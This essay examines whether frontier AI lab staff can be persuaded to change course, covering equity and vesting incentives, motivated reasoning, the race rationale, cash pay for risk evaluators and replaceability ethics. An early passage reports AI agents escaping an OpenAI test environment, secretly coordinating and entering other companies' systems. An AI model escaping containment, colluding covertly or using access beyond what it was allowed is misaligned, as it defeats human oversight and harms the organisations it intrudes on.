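# Can AI Researchers and Lab Employees Be Persuaded to Change Course? Individual Conscience and Institutional Incentives

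## What is being asked, and how lab employees are paid

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their senior staff say publicly that this technology could kill everyone, yet they keep building it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reported both statements in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI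 companies are “gambling with our lives”*. According to Marks, companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Anthropic told investors something similar when it registered its shares for sale in October 2026. It listed "existential risks to humanity" among more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot".

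Part of the alarm came from events that summer. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; outside investigators found that they belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that had coordinated in secret, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems during tests, and Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026) noted that the company listed these incidents among the risks in its prospectus. Both companies paused some training while they investigated.

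Discussions of whether AI developers can be persuaded to change course often conflate three questions. The first is whether pay, career and company loyalty lead developers to rate the risk lower than the evidence warrants. The second is whether argument or new evidence can change what an individual developer believes and does. The third is whether a company trains or releases anything differently because some of its people have changed their minds.

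Persuading an employee may not change what she does, and what she does may not change the company's course. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent, reads the arguments and raises her estimate to 15. She stays because she thinks her replacement would be less careful, and the next training run starts on schedule. A colleague who also believes 15 percent resigns, but the company fills his post in two months and keeps its schedule. A year later, an accident in testing leads the chief executive to halt a run, though nobody at the company has changed their estimate of the risk. Proof of bias would not settle what the true risk is either, because the engineer's share options may have strongly influenced her 2 percent estimate and it could still be closer to the truth than 15.

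Hubinger's figure is evidence against the crudest claim about bias, that people paid by a lab cannot admit to a large risk. Their pay could still affect other judgements, such as whether their own work at the lab makes the outcome better.

### Salary, shares and the cost of leaving

Lab employees receive a salary and equity, a stake in the company. The salaries are high by ordinary standards, but at Anthropic the equity is now worth far more, including for staff well outside research. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that in May 2024 the company advertised an administrative job managing executives' calendars and expense claims at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, with equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

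The equity comes mainly as stock options and restricted stock units. A stock option gives the employee the right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, called the exercise price. Options that Anthropic granted in 2024 had an average exercise price of $1.30, and the company sold its shares to the public in November 2026 at $83. An option at that average price therefore gained $81.70 before tax. Ten thousand of them, for example, would have gained $817,000, more than four years of the top salary in that advertisement. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share, at no charge, once they have met certain conditions.

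The main condition on equity is time. Equity "vests" in portions, and the employee owns only the portions that have vested. At Silicon Valley start-ups, vesting customarily takes four years, and no shares vest until the end of a minimum period called the "cliff", traditionally one year. The rest then usually vests monthly. Companies vary these terms, and some have shortened or dropped the cliff.

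The table below uses round, invented numbers. An engineer with a $300,000 salary receives stock units worth $4 million when granted, vesting on the customary four-year schedule with a one-year cliff. The columns show what she keeps and loses by resigning at different dates, first if the share price has not changed and then if it has tripled.

| Leaves after | Keeps (price unchanged) | Forfeits (price unchanged) | Keeps (price tripled) | Forfeits (price tripled) |
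|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $0 | $4 million | $0 | $12 million |
| 12 months | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| 24 months | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| 36 months | $3 million | $1 million | $9 million | $3 million |

If the engineer leaves after two years, when the share price has tripled, she gives up shares worth $6 million, or twenty years of salary. She would have earned $3.3 million in each of the two remaining years, compared with the $1.3 million a year the company offered when it hired her. So the faster a company grows, the more its staff lose by leaving, whatever they think of its conduct. A rival lab can offer her new shares to replace the ones she loses, but a university or a charity cannot, so changing labs costs her much less than leaving the industry.

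Anthropic's filings show how much its staff stood to lose. Option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), which carried Reuters' account. The remaining $46 billion or so still depended on further service. Split evenly among the company's 5,300 employees, those unvested gains would come to about $8.7 million each, though nothing suggests that the split is even. Employees also hold stock units, for which Anthropic had yet to book $23.7 billion of expense on 30 June, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported. The company expected to book it over an average of about 2.1 years, which is a rough measure of how long current employees will have this financial incentive to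 stay. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five have joined since.

Employees who resign keep their vested shares, so those shares give them no reason to stay. But as long as they hold the shares, their wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its employees have few ways to sell their shares. The usual one is a tender offer, a company-arranged sale in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. Anthropic completed one in April 2026, covering about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of about $4.66 billion. Current and former employees could take part, and they offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Anyone who did sell got less than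 a third of the November price. The reluctance to sell suggests that staff expected the company to grow, but it is poor evidence about how dangerous they think the work is, since a person can expect both a rising share price and a serious chance of disaster.

A stock market listing does not let employees sell all their shares at once. Under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing, eligible Anthropic staff could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day and may sell a further 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date well in advance, as Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explained. The full timetable, which also covers founders and outside investors, runs beyond the second-quarter results for 2027, according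 to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. An employee who resigned in December 2026 to criticise the company would usually still have had most of their wealth in its shares.

Anthropic did not disclose individual stakes below the top, so what any other employee holds is guesswork. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024, worth around $1 billion at the price range the company proposed before listing. Figures for everyone else come from outside firms' models. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, put about 5,100 employees above $1 million and about 600 above $100 million, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reported. Sacra, a research firm, counted only vested equity and put roughly 2,800 current and former employees above $1 million. An earlier report in The Observer, also citing Hill, put only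 about 50 people above $100 million, according to another Financial Express article, also titled *Anthropic IPO*. Because the two figures attributed to Hill differ twelvefold, all of these estimates are better treated as orders of magnitude. The average of over $40 million per employee in Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, needs the same caution, because a few hundred very large early holdings would pull it far above what a typical employee has.

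Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. His firm benefits from enthusiasm for such shares, and low turnover could also mean that staff believe in the company's purpose. Anthropic has tried to distinguish belief from financial motives when hiring by asking candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, according to Fore, in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Candidates can easily hide a financial motive, so the question can screen out only those who admit to one.

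Some of the money will go to charity. Anthropic has reserved about 934 million shares to match employees' donations, and each of the seven co-founders has pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, though the pledges are voluntary and revocable. People who plan to donate their shares still have an incentive to keep the share price high, because it determines how much they can give.

### What the companies were worth in December 2026

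Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the first frontier AI company to do so. It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* called the offering a record. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the day at about $97.17.

Press reports of the company's value that week ranged from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, partly because they counted different sets of shares. At the closing price, existing shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, and the "fully diluted" total, which includes shares that options and other awards could still create, was about $1.8 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The $2 trillion figure in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reflects early trading. By 1 December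 the company's value was about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

OpenAI remained private. Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, and in September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By 1 December it had lowered its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and postponed its listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027. Accounts differ on whether the round has closed. Exame described it as still open on 1 December, while Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion at the same valuation. OpenAI's stock-based pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its staff are still waiting for a listing, while Anthropic has listed and its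 staff are waiting for the lock-up to end. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has traded publicly for two decades, so its employees have no such single event to wait for.

### Who can decide what

A researcher at a lab can decide which experiment to run, which project to ask for, what to write in an internal review and whether to resign, but not whether the company trains a larger model. Safety teams test models and recommend safeguards. How binding their recommendations are depends on the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties stated model capabilities to required safeguards, and on the executives who apply it. Executives control the budget, the computing power, the training schedule and the release dates. They made the decisions to pause training in summer 2026, and OpenAI's executives decided to begin training, on 28 August, a model well beyond the most capable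 one the company had released. The board of directors can replace the chief executive but relies on the executives for most of what it knows.

Anthropic combines this with an unusual governance structure. It is a public benefit corporation, legally required to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees receive a special class of share that pays no money and carries a vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the terms as allowing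 the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

Ordinary shareholders have little control over such a company, and Anthropic warned them that they may find it hard to replace its directors or managers. A single employee has hardly more, except by convincing one of the founders or trustees. The founders also have the most money at stake. Together they own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. If pay does bias judgement, the bias would matter most among the founders, and the structure was designed to exempt only the trustees from it.

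At Google DeepMind, the decision can be made even further from the researcher. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in July 2026 over a Pentagon contract signed by Google, the parent company. Turner doubts that any one company's decision would be enough. In an interview with NDTV, he asked how long it would be, if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped, before another company came along that saw no need to slow down.

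## The argument that pay and careers bias risk estimates

An employee with most of her wealth in a lab's shares has a reason to hope that its models are safe. Critics of the labs infer that outsiders should not take her estimate of the risk at face value. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers gain if people judge the risk from AI to be low.
2. People with a stake in a question tend to judge it in their own favour.
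3. The evidence on AI risk is loose enough to let them do so.
4. Outsiders should therefore discount developers' estimates.

To discount an estimate is to give it less weight, which is different from believing the opposite.

Few people on any side dispute that the evidence is loose. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* called the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" and described lab employees' percentages as guesswork. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objected that insiders were assigning probabilities without any framework. An engineer who overestimates a bridge's strength may learn of the error when the bridge fails a load test. Nobody has a comparable test for a superintelligent system, so a wishful or alarmist estimate can survive for years, and we can't tell from the looseness of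 the evidence whether estimates are too low or too high.

### How a company's estimate could end up too low

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Suppose an engineer finds that a new model deceived its users in 3 of 200 test runs. She wants the model to ship, so she asks whether the test was realistic, finds a flaw and runs the test again. Each check is reasonable, but she checks only the unwelcome results, so she corrects the errors that exaggerate the danger and misses the ones that hide it. After a few years her estimate of the risk is too low, even though she can defend each step that led to it. Experiments on self-serving judgement support this general tendency, though none of them involved stakes like hers.

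A company can also end up with a low risk estimate even if none of its employees reasons badly. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Vojta Kovarik imagined a company that must choose between a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. A company that cared only about money would take the gamble, because it would lose no more if the world ended than if it went bankrupt. Kovarik asked how the company could take the gamble if every employee would prefer to lose the market share, and one of his answers was selective hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent and applicants' guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent. If only those who guess below 8 percent take the job, the staff will sincerely believe, on average, that the risk is 4 percent, without anyone having changed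 their mind.

Kovarik offered his list of mechanisms as proof that such a company could exist, and did not claim to know how much each one matters. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao tried to answer that question in the comments. Leogao wrote that selective hiring is "very real" and that candidates do much of the selecting, since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI.

Others join and then leave. According to leogao, people who care a lot about the danger often become very stressed, and most who leave do so because they feel sidelined or unhappy, seldom because the company fires them. Each departure lowers the average level of concern and leaves the remaining worried employees with fewer allies, which gives them more reason to leave too. Rapid growth further reduces their influence. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year that leogao had worked there, and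 many recruits brought the culture of their previous employer with them. By leogao's guess, the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not consider extinction a serious possibility. This is one employee's first-hand impression rather than a survey, but it fits the pattern that selection and attrition would produce.

Anthropic draws people who are already worried about AI, so selection should, in part, raise the average risk estimate among its staff. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI takeover, moved there in November 2025 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at the company. But worried people take jobs at Anthropic only if they also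 think that working there helps. Hiring can therefore leave the company with a high average estimate of the danger and a one-sided view of whether the company's existence reduces that danger.

Limits on sharing information inside a lab could have a similar effect. In Kovarik's example, recognising a risk requires knowing three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know one of them. leogao was sceptical, saying that OpenAI had not often restricted information internally, and doubted that the restrictions it did have determined who worried about extinction. leogao also argued that teams in a large company fail to talk to each other even when no one is keeping them apart, and that getting them to talk is often not enough to change what they do.

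Status among colleagues probably matters more than pay. Companies promote people whose work is obviously useful to them. At OpenAI, leogao wrote, safety research gets "a huge boost" if it also improves the model or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. Researchers therefore drift towards problems with today's models and away from those a far more capable system might pose, and over time the company learns most about the dangers that threaten its products. In leogao's view, many senior people no longer work for money. They want to achieve something great in their field or be part of something important, and that can be as hard to give up as shares. One Anthropic employee who holds equity argued, in an online exchange with Carlsmith, that social and professional surroundings distort judgement far more than equity does. The claim is self-serving, since it makes the shares look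 harmless, but it is plausible.

The options for reducing this bias depend on which channel matters most. Changing how a company pays its staff might reduce motivated reasoning, but would do little to change who applies. And if worried employees tend to leave, an outsider who persuades more employees to worry may only cause more departures.

### How much a stake should count

We can calculate the size of the discount in a hypothetical case. An outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the risk from AI is high and asks an expert, who answers "high" or "low". A disinterested expert says "low" 30 percent of the time when the risk is high and 90 percent of the time when it is low. An expert with a stake says "low" more often, 60 percent of the time when the risk is high and 98 percent when it is low.

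Across 200 such cases, 100 with a high risk and 100 with a low one, the disinterested expert would say "low" in 30 of the high-risk cases and 90 of the low-risk ones. Of those 120 answers, 30 would be wrong, so after hearing "low" the outsider should put the chance of a high risk at 30/120, or 25 percent. The expert with a stake would say "low" 158 times and be wrong in 60 of them, so the chance would be 60/158, or about 38 percent. The same counting gives the figures for "high".

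| Expert | Says "low" when risk is high | Says "low" when risk is low | Chance of high risk after "low" | Chance of high risk after "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |
| Staked | 60% | 98% | 38% | 95% |

Reassurance from an expert whose pay or career is at stake is still evidence, but it changes an outsider's risk estimate about half as much as reassurance from a disinterested expert. Her warning changes the estimate more than a disinterested expert's would, because she rarely gives one without cause. On these numbers, a lab employee who says the danger is high deserves more belief than a professor who says the same.

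Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems. If a second expert with a financial stake independently judged the risk to be low, the probability that it is high would fall from 38 to 27 percent, but it would hardly change if she gave the same answer for the same reason as the first, because they share an employer and a vesting schedule.

Many people think that a stake in AI also raises risk estimates, whereas the argument so far assumes that it only lowers them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many observers took Hubinger's September 2026 post for either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is.

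Suppose a quarter of staked experts say "high" to promote the product, whatever the risk, and the rest behave as before. In the 100 high-risk cases, 25 say "high" for publicity and 40 percent of the other 75 say it sincerely, for a total of 55. In the 100 low-risk cases, the total is 25 plus 2 percent of 75, or 26.5. The chance that the risk is high after a staked expert says "high" is now 55/81.5, or 67 percent, down from 95. If only a tenth had that motive, it would be 80 percent. The chance that the risk is high after a staked expert says "low" stays at 38 percent, because nobody says "low" for publicity. So even a fairly uncommon marketing motive would remove much of the extra weight of an insider's warning.

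An opinion article in The Straits Times from April 2026, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, argued that AI companies have a marketing motive for calling their own models dangerous. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous, then later released it, and achieved little beyond greater public curiosity. Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release while the company was preparing to sell shares. The article also cited research from the 1940s onward which found that admitting the weaknesses of a case can make it more persuasive, especially to sceptical audiences.

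The long history of concern about extinction is evidence against the charge. AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product (testimony on openparliament.ca). Big Technology pointed out that the warnings had prompted politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which could cost the companies revenue and hurt their share sales. Anthropic's share sale went on to break records, so the warnings did not prevent its success, but that does not show they helped.

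The content of the warning also matters. The marketing theory fits the claim that Mythos can find unknown flaws in operating systems, an ability customers would pay for, much better than it fits Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan for aligning a superintelligent system. An outsider could reasonably apply the 67 percent to the first statement and something nearer 95 to the second. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and no longer works for any lab, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, Axios noted, which is close to what several executives say. He has no shares to promote, at least not as an employee.

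### Critics have stakes too

People who warn about AI also have salaries, donors and reputations that could bias their estimates. Mechanize is a start-up whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. Its founders wrote an essay criticising the case for likely extinction made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that now mostly warns the public about AI. One reader replied that he found it hard to read the founders in good faith, given their business. Another answered that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that donors would probably stop giving if the two men announced that the risk was very low.

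The two sides' financial stakes differ in size. Defenders of MIRI pointed out that a safety researcher at OpenAI could earn $310,000 to $460,000 in salary and perhaps another $500,000 in equity. They argued that Soares, at least, was probably giving up money by staying at MIRI, whereas success could make a Mechanize founder a billionaire. Yudkowsky said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind, and that he had already sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. One of Mechanize's founders replied that he had publicly argued against the case for AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company.

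Evidence that an opinion predates the money is more useful than assurances about motive. Money that arrived in 2025 cannot have caused an opinion published in 2023, although it can make the opinion harder to give up.

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that people have incentives to predict catastrophe. Big Technology listed some, not all of them financial, that are open to former lab employees who speak out: podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. It added that these incentives do not invalidate the warnings.

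The accusation of bias can be made against any estimate of the risk, so it doesn't help an outsider decide whom to believe. Developers can be accused of protecting their shares when they say the risk is low and of marketing when they say it is high. Critics who say it is high can be accused of protecting their donations.

The claim that pay and careers bias risk estimates is useful when it can be tested. If equity biases judgement, people who join a lab should then lower their risk estimates by more than similar people who turned down an offer. Employees should also become more worried after selling their shares, and those with large holdings should be less worried than equally informed colleagues with small ones. Testing these predictions would require tracking the same people over time and recording their holdings, so a survey of researchers' beliefs alone is not enough.

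### The race rationale

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued that if the companies believe their products might destroy humanity, the only moral response is to stop at once and use every resource to stop the other labs as well. On this view, a developer who warns of extinction and keeps working is either insincere or behaving very badly.

Developers mainly answer with the race rationale, which a person can accept without being biased and while still thinking the danger is enormous. The argument is that others will build the technology whether or not a careful company takes part, that the outcome depends on how careful the leading companies are, and that a company at the frontier can reduce the risk in ways that outsiders cannot. On this view, a careful company should stay in the race if those benefits exceed the harm it does by speeding the race up.

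Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended the reasoning in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks the AI race has almost nothing to do with the coordination problem many people see in it, where every company would rather slow down but none dares to do so alone. In his view, too many of the players do not believe in the risk or do not mind it. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, its rivals would celebrate and find recruiting easier. Even if everyone who shares his concerns kept away from AI companies, he expects AI development would slow only slightly. By staying, he argues, Anthropic can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, test rules that governments could later impose, and gather evidence about what powerful models do.

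Carlsmith is more reluctant. He does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the present risk, and he thinks the only viable reason to build it is the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways". He would support enforceable limits that stopped every company, including Anthropic. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

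Pay and career interests could bias this reasoning without changing an employee's headline estimate. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if her company stays in the race and 22 percent if it withdraws, because less careful firms would take over its customers and staff. On those figures the company should stay. But if a disinterested person with the same knowledge would say 19 percent for withdrawal, because the race would slow down, the company should leave. An error of three points, in a guess that nobody can check, would have reversed the decision, while the employee would still tell reporters 20 percent. Her candour about the overall danger is therefore weak evidence that she has judged her company's part in it fairly.

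There is some reason to suspect errors of this sort. A commenter on Kovarik's post thought the race rationale was at least as important as the mechanisms Kovarik described, and that it was a sensible policy if a company really will use its power well. The commenter worried that people at so many different companies believe their own employer would do better than whoever would replace it. Several of them could be right, but the staff of the least careful company cannot be. leogao reported that people at OpenAI "absolutely do" justify their work by saying that someone else would do it otherwise. The belief that rivals will not slow down also suits everyone who would lose money by slowing down. It may still be true, and the way to find out is to examine how rivals respond when someone offers them terms for slowing down.

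### What insiders say about their own stake

Karnofsky has an unusually large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is a co-founder and the company's president. In 2025 his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated that the family's stake was worth tens, and conceivably hundreds, of millions of dollars. By the time Anthropic went public, the founders' holdings, most of them pledged to charity, were worth far more.

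Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the concern was "totally legitimate". He said that when people at a company talk, listeners should think about their incentives: "You shouldn't trust them." He added that he had never cared much about money and did not expect anyone to believe him. He advised people to examine the arguments and consider how each speaker's views might be distorted, by ideology as well as by pay. Wiblin replied that outsiders often lack the information to do that. Outsiders can follow the advice when they assess the general case for staying at the frontier, which Karnofsky made in public, but not when they assess an internal decision about whether a particular model is safe to release, because they see little of the evidence.

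Before he started work at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the company might be an echo chamber and that his equity might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt it commercially. He planned to keep in touch with people who disagreed with the company and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or for his shares to lose their value. Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI and would need its approval only for writing about his own work there. Because he published his views before joining, others can check whether they soften, which is a better test than introspection. The Anthropic employee who took part in the exchange with Carlsmith said he hardly ever thought about his equity when arguing for commercially costly measures, and someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

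In the same exchange, Adam Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was taking equity at all. Carlsmith answered that he would accept it, and the conflict of interest, for now. He gave weight to what he could donate, and also to security, freedom and helping his family.

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Scholl (2024) argued that nearly everyone at AI companies who might have to raise the alarm holds equity, which would probably lose value if their employers stopped releasing models. Scholl therefore proposed that companies pay these employees in cash.

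One objection is that an evaluator is more convincing if she sacrifices a lot to warn of a risk, which is the reasoning behind the 95 percent above. Scholl replied that a company should act on the estimate, and that if it needs proof of sacrifice first, its process for managing risk is broken. That seems right as a way to design the process. A sacrifice can also convince people only if she makes it, and her equity gives her a reason not to.

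Expense is a weaker objection. A commenter estimated that a lab with a thousand mid-level technical staff would need about $600 million a year in extra cash to replace their equity, but only a small fraction of those staff evaluate risk. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Scholl had in mind the company's leaders as well as its safety staff, and the leaders are the least likely to give up their shares. Carlsmith also warned that if cash pay came to less than colleagues earn in equity, researchers who care about both money and safety would have a reason to choose other work.

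Paying an evaluator in cash instead of shares would not make her independent, since she could still fear for her salary, promotion and standing with colleagues. It also would not affect the shares she already owns, and at Anthropic the lock-up may stop her from selling them.

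## The argument over whether one person's refusal matters

Suppose a lab employee weighs the evidence as fairly as she can, allowing for the influence of her shares and career, and concludes that her company should not train its next model. Even if most of her colleagues privately agree, the company can still train it, because each employee controls only their own work and has reasons to continue.

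Katja Grace set out two such reasons in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one of her examples, a person must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. He values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as his career. Removing the risk is therefore worth less to him than a tenth of his career, and he would lose more than that by calling off the project. He would get the benefit of going ahead, while other people would bear almost all of the harm.

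The other reason is that he may expect someone else to deploy the model anyway. Take a colleague who values the future 80 times as much as her career and would lose half her career by refusing. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse, since removing the risk is worth 0.8 of a career to her. But if she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that someone else will go ahead, refusing is worth only 0.08 of a career, less than the half she would lose, so she deploys the model. This creates a collective action problem in which a company staffed entirely by people like her would release the model, even though they would all be better off if they all refused.

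Grace expected such situations to be common partly because the catastrophe might come decades after the decision. But some lab employees fear a disaster within ten years, which they expect would kill them and their families too, so they also have a selfish reason to refuse. If they expect to be replaced, however, they can't expect refusing to protect them.

### What a resignation removes

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person refused. The strongest version of the replaceability argument is that an employee who resigns only passes her work to the next applicant. Frontier labs pay well and attract many candidates, so someone will take the job. That person will probably worry less about the risk than she did, because the most worried candidates do not apply. Her resignation therefore barely slows the dangerous research, makes the company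 slightly less careful, and costs her a salary she could have donated. The race rationale applies the same reasoning to a whole company.

The amount of work a company loses when someone resigns depends on how long the post stays empty and how productive the replacement is. Suppose an engineer resigns who would have stayed for two more years. Her post is vacant for six months, so the company loses 0.5 person-years of work. For the remaining eighteen months, her replacement is 90 percent as productive as she was, so the company loses another 0.15. The total loss is 0.65 person-years, about a third of what she would have done. These figures are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with different ones.

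| Case | Vacancy | Replacement's productivity | Person-years lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful talent | 2 months | 100% | 0.17 |
| The example above | 6 months | 90% | 0.65 |
| Scarce talent | 12 months | 70% | 1.30 |
| No replacement | 24 months | none | 2.00 |
| Keener replacement | 3 months | 120% | −0.10 (a gain) |

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says the replaceability argument, that someone else would do the job anyway, is not "that strong". A company that offers someone a job has probably judged her better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she would do more harm than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies cannot find enough good people. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight. Any exact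 estimate is indeed doubtful, but an employee who says her leaving would change nothing is also making an estimate, that the effect is zero, which is unlikely.

The effect also depends on where she goes. If a rival lab creates a new post for her, it gains two person-years while her old employer loses 0.65. The two labs together then gain 1.35, provided that her replacement comes from outside the frontier labs. If she instead takes an existing post that someone equally good would have filled at once, the rival gains nothing and the labs together lose 0.65. Moving to a rival is therefore the way of leaving that requires the least sacrifice from her, but also the least likely to slow the industry down.

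The person-years worked at a lab include work that reduces risk. Being replaceable makes an employee's effect smaller but doesn't change whether it is good or bad. If her resignation removes only a third of what she adds to dangerous capabilities, it also removes only a third of what she adds to safety. She cannot assume that anyone could do the harmful part of her job but only she could do the useful part, unless she knows that her replacement would differ from her in that way.

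### George the chemist and the weapons scientist

In his half of Smart and Williams's 1973 book *Utilitarianism for and against*, the philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case in which the replacement would act differently from the person who refuses. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. He has small children and poor health. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such objections and will pursue the research more zealously. According to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”*, Williams thought utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, would tell George to accept.

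Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises Williams's two objections to that way of thinking. It makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. It also requires him to treat his deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation, which Williams thought incompatible with integrity. On Williams's view, an engineer can refuse to build a dangerous model without first showing that her refusal would slow anything down. 80,000 Hours accepts a milder version, that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it anyway.

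Jonathan Glover disagreed with Williams about the principle but still distrusted the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway. His 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) considers a scientist who admits that his country would be better off without chemical weapons research but says, truthfully, that if he does not do it someone else will. The same excuse would cover a hired killer or a police torturer who could be replaced. Glover thought that consequences should decide such cases, so he did not want to reject the excuse merely because it leads to repugnant results. He argued that even when someone else is certain to do the job, this does not show that the total consequences are equal.

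If the laboratory is going to employ someone, it is better that it employ a scientist who would not otherwise have done anything useful, because the one with scruples is then free to do useful work elsewhere. A refusal on principle can also slightly lower the standing of the research among colleagues, and it lets the person who refuses campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover was doubtful about taking the job and deliberately working slowly, because that would require constant deceit, and he thought people find it hard to confine deceit to one part of their lives.

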